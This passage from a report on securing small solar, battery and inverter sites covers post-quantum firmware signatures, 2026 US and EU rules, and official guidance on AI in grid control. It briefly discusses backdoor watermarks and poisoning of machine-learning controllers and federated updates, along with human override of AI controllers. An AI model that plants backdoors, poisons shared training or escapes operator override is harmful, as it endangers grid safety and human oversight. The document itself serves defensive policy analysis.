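On a grid controller, this kind of watermark is a backdoor that the owner installed. The secret inputs must be combinations that a real feeder cannot produce, and the output limits must still apply. A thief might also remove the watermark by retraining the model, since retraining removed the backdoor in the solar forecasts that Sievers and colleagues tested. For a small controller, a dated, signed record of how the owner trained the model may be more useful evidence.

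### Signatures that have to last for decades

Most digital signatures today depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a machine could calculate a supplier's private key from the public one and sign malicious firmware. Ounsworth (2025) calls this "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a mailing-list post. If the factory fixed the trusted key in hardware, no software update can replace it. An inverter installed in 2026 with a 20-year life has to resist forgeries until 2046.

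*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls the move to post-quantum firmware protection urgent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says in slides on the transition that hardware roots of trust have to change earlier than other systems, and that the lead time can easily reach a decade. It recommends two hash-based signature methods, LMS and XMSS, for firmware.

In a simple hash-based signature scheme, the supplier creates two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a file's hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each number. To sign the file, the supplier reveals the secret number that matches each bit's value. A device hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published list. Forging a signature would require reversing the hash function, which is believed to be hard even for a quantum computer.

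Each set of secret numbers is safe for only one file. A second signature would differ from the first in about half of the bits, which would reveal both numbers for those bits and make forgery much easier. LMS and XMSS therefore combine many one-time keys under a single public key. Monthly firmware updates over 20 years need 240 keys, so a set of 1,024 is plenty. Weekly model updates over the same period would need 1,040, so the supplier would have to choose a larger set at the start. The supplier must also never restore the signing equipment from a backup that lacks an up-to-date record of used keys.

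Other post-quantum signatures have no such limit but depend on newer mathematics. ML-DSA, a US standard, uses structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking some lattice problems of this kind. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the method doesn't break the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical, but the group expects the method to improve.

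Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a less established post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on.

These results support using hash-based signatures for the key that nobody can replace, and replaceable algorithms for everything above it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. If a gateway accepts firmware only with two valid signatures of different kinds, an attacker has to break both. Checking both signatures takes more memory and processing time, which old controllers may not have.

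Signatures on urgent substation messages must be fast as well as secure over the long term. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite work showing that quantum-resistant signatures can meet the strict time limits of some protection messages.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of AI models they had not yet released had led each company to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical and do not come from any one company's software. According to the companies, they don't affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

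The statement names no algorithms and the companies are withholding their methods, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on grid firmware, the certificates that identify DERs, or neither. Two days earlier, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had found no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

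The NSA had already told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order moved the deadline for the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Progress elsewhere appears slow. The head of one security company says that 95% of its customers' certificates still use RSA-2048, an older algorithm, and none are post-quantum (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

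Utilities can act without knowing which algorithms are weak. According to gHale, the NSA advises them to list where equipment uses cryptography, prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and buy devices with spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. The NSA also accepts that some equipment will need replacing. A grid operator's list should record how much power each device controls and whether its trusted key can change. Large plants with permanent keys should come first, because replacing their equipment takes the longest to plan and a forged update there would do the most damage.

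## What do laws and standards require, and what is in use today?

Much of what the earlier sections recommend is still voluntary, especially at small sites like A to E. Most binding rules cover large plants, manufacturers or personal data, and few mention AI.

### American rules for large plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory critical infrastructure protection standards for US grids, subject to federal approval. These standards cover the bulk electric system, which is broadly equipment at 100 kV or more. A solar or wind plant normally counts only if its capacity exceeds 75 MVA, or roughly 75 MW. Congress excluded local distribution from NERC's authority, so the standards don't apply to a 100 kW site on a feeder.

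A facility's duties increase with the harm its loss could cause. Major control centres must require a second login factor for remote access and check the source and integrity of new software. Smaller plants within the system have lighter duties, but since 1 April 2026 they have also had to control their suppliers' remote access.

The wind and solar farms attacked in Poland averaged about 40 MW, so a similar farm in the United States would fall below the 75 MVA threshold. NERC now also registers inverter-based plants of 20 MVA or more that connect at 60 kV or above, but its cybersecurity standards still apply only to equipment in the bulk electric system. A DERMS that controls thousands of small inverters can also fall outside those standards, even if the inverters together produce more than a large power station.

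State regulators can set rules for distribution networks. Their national association published cybersecurity baselines for these networks and for distributed energy resources (DERs) in 2024, but the baselines are voluntary. The cybersecurity companion to IEEE 1547-2018 is also only a guide.

### Foreign-made inverters and grid equipment

Two US federal measures in 2026 target foreign equipment, but only one applies to small sites. On 28 July, the US communications regulator added foreign-produced inverters that can communicate remotely to a list of equipment that cannot receive new authorisations (FCC, 2026). According to the government's security assessment, foreign companies could switch inverters off remotely or use them to collect data.

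On 20 August, a second notice from the FCC (2026) limited the ban to inverters that run in parallel with the grid and specified that wired connections count as well as wireless ones. It exempts inverters made in the United States if domestic parts make up more than 65% of component costs, and those that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. The ban therefore covers a foreign household inverter with Wi-Fi, however good its security.

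The listing also restricts changes to inverters that the FCC has already authorised. The FCC waived this restriction for software and firmware updates that protect consumers, but not for hardware changes, according to the law firm Stoel Rives in *It Happened* (2026). The waiver ends on 1 January 2029, according to another law firm, Thompson Hine (2026). An inverter installed in 2026 may need security fixes until 2046, so unless the FCC extends the waiver, the ban could leave known flaws in place.

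Foreign producers can apply for an exemption until 1 January 2028. According to Stoel Rives, approval depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States, not on the product's security.

The other measure is the White House's executive order of 26 August, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). It covers inverters, batteries, relays and remote terminal units, along with their firmware and remote access, but excludes local distribution. It bars a purchase only after the Energy Secretary has determined that the supplier has links to a covered foreign entity and that the purchase poses an undue risk. The secretary can also order owners to isolate, disconnect or replace installed equipment, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements are available.

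Bonner's *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (2026) reported on 2 November that the order had not yet taken effect. The Energy Department's rules are due around 24 December 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). Buyers already face some risk because the rules will apply to transactions begun after 26 August.

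*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups support the aim but object to restrictions based on geography rather than on what equipment can do. Bonner's sources want the government to build on NERC's standards. The argument for considering a supplier's origin is that a hostile manufacturer can sign malicious firmware with its own genuine key, which no signature check would catch. But the Polish attackers needed no help from a manufacturer, and an American inverter with a factory password would be equally vulnerable to them.

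Lithuania does not allow companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, to remotely control solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW.

### European rules and their dates

| EU law | Whom it binds | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity cybersecurity network code | Companies that national authorities identify as important to cross-border electricity flows | In force since 13 June 2024, with duties phased in |
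| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products and software | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI safety components in electricity supply | Originally 2 August 2026, postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The network code requires regular risk assessments and sets stricter controls for companies whose failure would do the most damage. Whether these stricter controls apply depends on a company's impact rather than the size of each plant, so they could cover an aggregator that controls many small batteries, but almost certainly not the owner of site C.

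The Cyber Resilience Act affects small sites by regulating the products they buy. Manufacturers already have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised changes, and security updates for their expected period of use, normally at least five years. A factory password shared by every device would probably not meet those requirements. However, most of the Act's duties don't apply to products sold before that date, including the inverters already on the grid, unless someone substantially modifies them.

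Under the AI Act, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a learned intrusion detector would probably not qualify, but a model that disconnects an overloaded transformer probably would. A battery dispatcher that follows prices is harder to classify, because its main purpose is commercial but a bad decision could push a feeder outside its voltage limits.

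High-risk systems must keep logs, let a person intervene or stop them, and resist poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. An operator must be able to switch off a controller that acts every few seconds, but doesn't have to approve each action. Under the Act, a system that keeps learning, for example through federated learning, doesn't need a new assessment each time it retrains if the provider described the planned changes in the original one.

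### Rules on meter data

In the EU, meter readings linked to an identifiable household are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies may collect only what they need for a stated purpose, which favours processing the data at the meter. A factory's load curve is usually a trade secret rather than personal data, so its owner has to rely on contracts.

A scheme that uses federated learning may still fall under these rules. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Since attackers can sometimes reconstruct meter readings from unprotected updates, a utility should assume that model updates from households are personal data.

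The United States has no single federal law on meter data. California restricts what utilities may share without a customer's consent. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that the city utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the Constitution when it collected readings every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. The court noted that the city was not collecting the readings for law enforcement.

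### The December 2025 guidance on AI

On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published the most specific official advice on AI in industrial control. The advice is voluntary.

The agencies say staff can review an AI's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. When the AI has active control, a problem can grow before anyone notices it, so the agencies want safety thresholds or a second sensor to trigger human intervention. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its decisions from those of a person or an ordinary program.

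Operators should decide in advance how poor a model's output must be before control returns to a non-AI system. Staff should also practise working without the AI, or they may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

The advice is to push data out of the control network without giving an outside system permanent access. Federated learning only partly fits this advice because each round also brings a new model back into the network, so 50 rounds of training mean 50 deliveries. To avoid giving outside computers standing access, the gateway at site C could start each connection itself and fetch the model from a staging server. It could then check the model's signature before loading it.

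The agencies advise buyers to ask suppliers where their products use AI, whether the owner can turn the AI off, and whether the products work without the supplier's cloud. They acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT. They also leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

### Systems in use

The AI that controls large numbers of small devices mostly runs in a central cloud, while models on local devices mostly provide advice. In New York, for example, National Grid is installing Landis+Gyr meters with software from the company Sense, which recognises household appliances from the electrical waveform. The software only gives customers information and does not switch anything on or off, so there is no action to override.

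Octopus Energy, a British supplier, uses its Kraken platform to control when customers' cars charge. Drivers can override it by starting a charge immediately. Kraken collects data from many homes in one place, which local control is meant to avoid.

UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south and east of England, has come closer to local control with its Constellation project. The company put protection and control software on computers inside trial substations. If a substation loses its link to the central system, the local software keeps managing nearby generators. During such an outage, the control room may be unable to override the software remotely. The project relies mainly on control logic designed by engineers, so it is better evidence for local control than for control by machine learning.

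In South Australia, the network operator sends solar sites changing limits on how much power they may export. If a site loses its connection, its limit drops to a fixed low value, typically 1.5 kW, with no AI model at the site making the decision. This simple fallback is widely used there, and the fixed limit of 75 kW per site proposed for A to E works in much the same way.

Some uses of AI are further from live control. US Energy Department officials say they use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

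No utility appears to be using federated learning for routine grid control. The studies described earlier used recorded data or simulations. Blakely published detection and false denial rates, but public descriptions of the deployed systems don't include such rates, so buyers have little basis for comparing products on security.

### Which defences the rules require

Britain's rules for private electric car chargers show that governments can require specific defences in small devices. Since the end of 2022, new chargers have needed a password that is unique to the device or set by the owner, encrypted communications and a secure boot check. They must also delay the start of charging by a random time, up to ten minutes by default, so that thousands don't switch on together. The owner can cancel the delay.

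| Defence | Position for small sites |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings and protection against altered software | Mandatory for new British car chargers, and for most new connected products in the EU from December 2027 |
| Random delays before many devices act | Mandatory for new British car chargers |
| A person able to stop the AI | Mandatory for high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027, recommended by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
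| Resistance to poisoning and adversarial inputs | Mandatory for high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027 |
| Return to non-AI control | Recommended by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
| Attestation before a device receives a model | Not specifically required |
| Filtering or masking of federated updates | Not specifically required |
| Local refusal of an authenticated but unsafe instruction | Not specifically required |

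General duties may still lead companies to adopt some of the defences in the last three rows. For example, a provider of high-risk AI could filter federated updates to meet the AI Act's requirement to guard against poisoning, and a utility could mask updates to comply with the GDPR. No such duty supports local refusal, and some grid rules make it legally risky.

### The cost to small operators

Security costs more per kilowatt at small sites because many of the costs are fixed. A secure gateway that costs $2,000 adds $20 per kilowatt at a 100 kW site but only 2 cents per kilowatt at a 100 MW plant. An attacker who controls thousands of sites can threaten the whole grid, but no individual owner has much reason to pay to prevent that, and owners of small sites can reasonably argue that their site could do little damage by itself.

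Putting the duty on manufacturers spreads the cost across all the devices they sell. If secure boot costs $1 million to develop and the manufacturer sells 100,000 inverters, it adds $10 to each, plus the cost of any extra hardware. But the manufacturer cannot set the limits for a particular feeder or make sure the installer changes a password. It makes sense for manufacturers to secure the device, the grid operator to supply the feeder's limits, and the site owner to have as little to configure as possible.

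Lawyers expect the executive order's country-based ban to make projects slower and more expensive, according to Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*. Replacements for banned equipment may also be scarce, because China makes at least 80% of the world's supply of some grid equipment, including lithium-ion batteries, according to International Energy Agency figures in Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency*.

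### Who pays for a refused instruction?

Grid connection rules generally assume that a device will follow instructions. The EU's code for generators requires units as small as 800 watts to be able to stop producing power within five seconds of an instruction. Neither this code nor the two-second rule in IEEE 1547-2018 makes a clear exception for a genuine instruction that a gateway classifies as unsafe.

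Suppose the gateway at site C wrongly refuses an order to shut down, and the resulting overvoltage damages a neighbour's appliances. The site owner may have breached the connection agreement, even though the supplier wrote the check that refused the order and the grid operator may have provided the wrong limits. If owners carry all the liability, they will turn the check off, but they could then face a claim after an attack it would have stopped. If suppliers carry it, they will set thresholds so loose that the check rarely refuses anything.

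A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. The neighbour could claim for damage to household property, but the directive does not cover a utility's lost revenue or damage to equipment used only for business.

Contracts will have to settle the rest. The grid operator and the site owner could agree on when a gateway may reject an order and what it must do next, and treat a rejection within those terms as compliance. The supplier would pay if its software departed from the agreed rule. The grid operator would bear the cost if the software followed the rule but blocked a legitimate order, because the operator chose the limits and the whole feeder benefits from the protection.

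Each gateway would need to keep a signed record of the instruction, the readings and the calculation behind every refusal. The record could stay at the site, and the owner would disclose only the few minutes in dispute.
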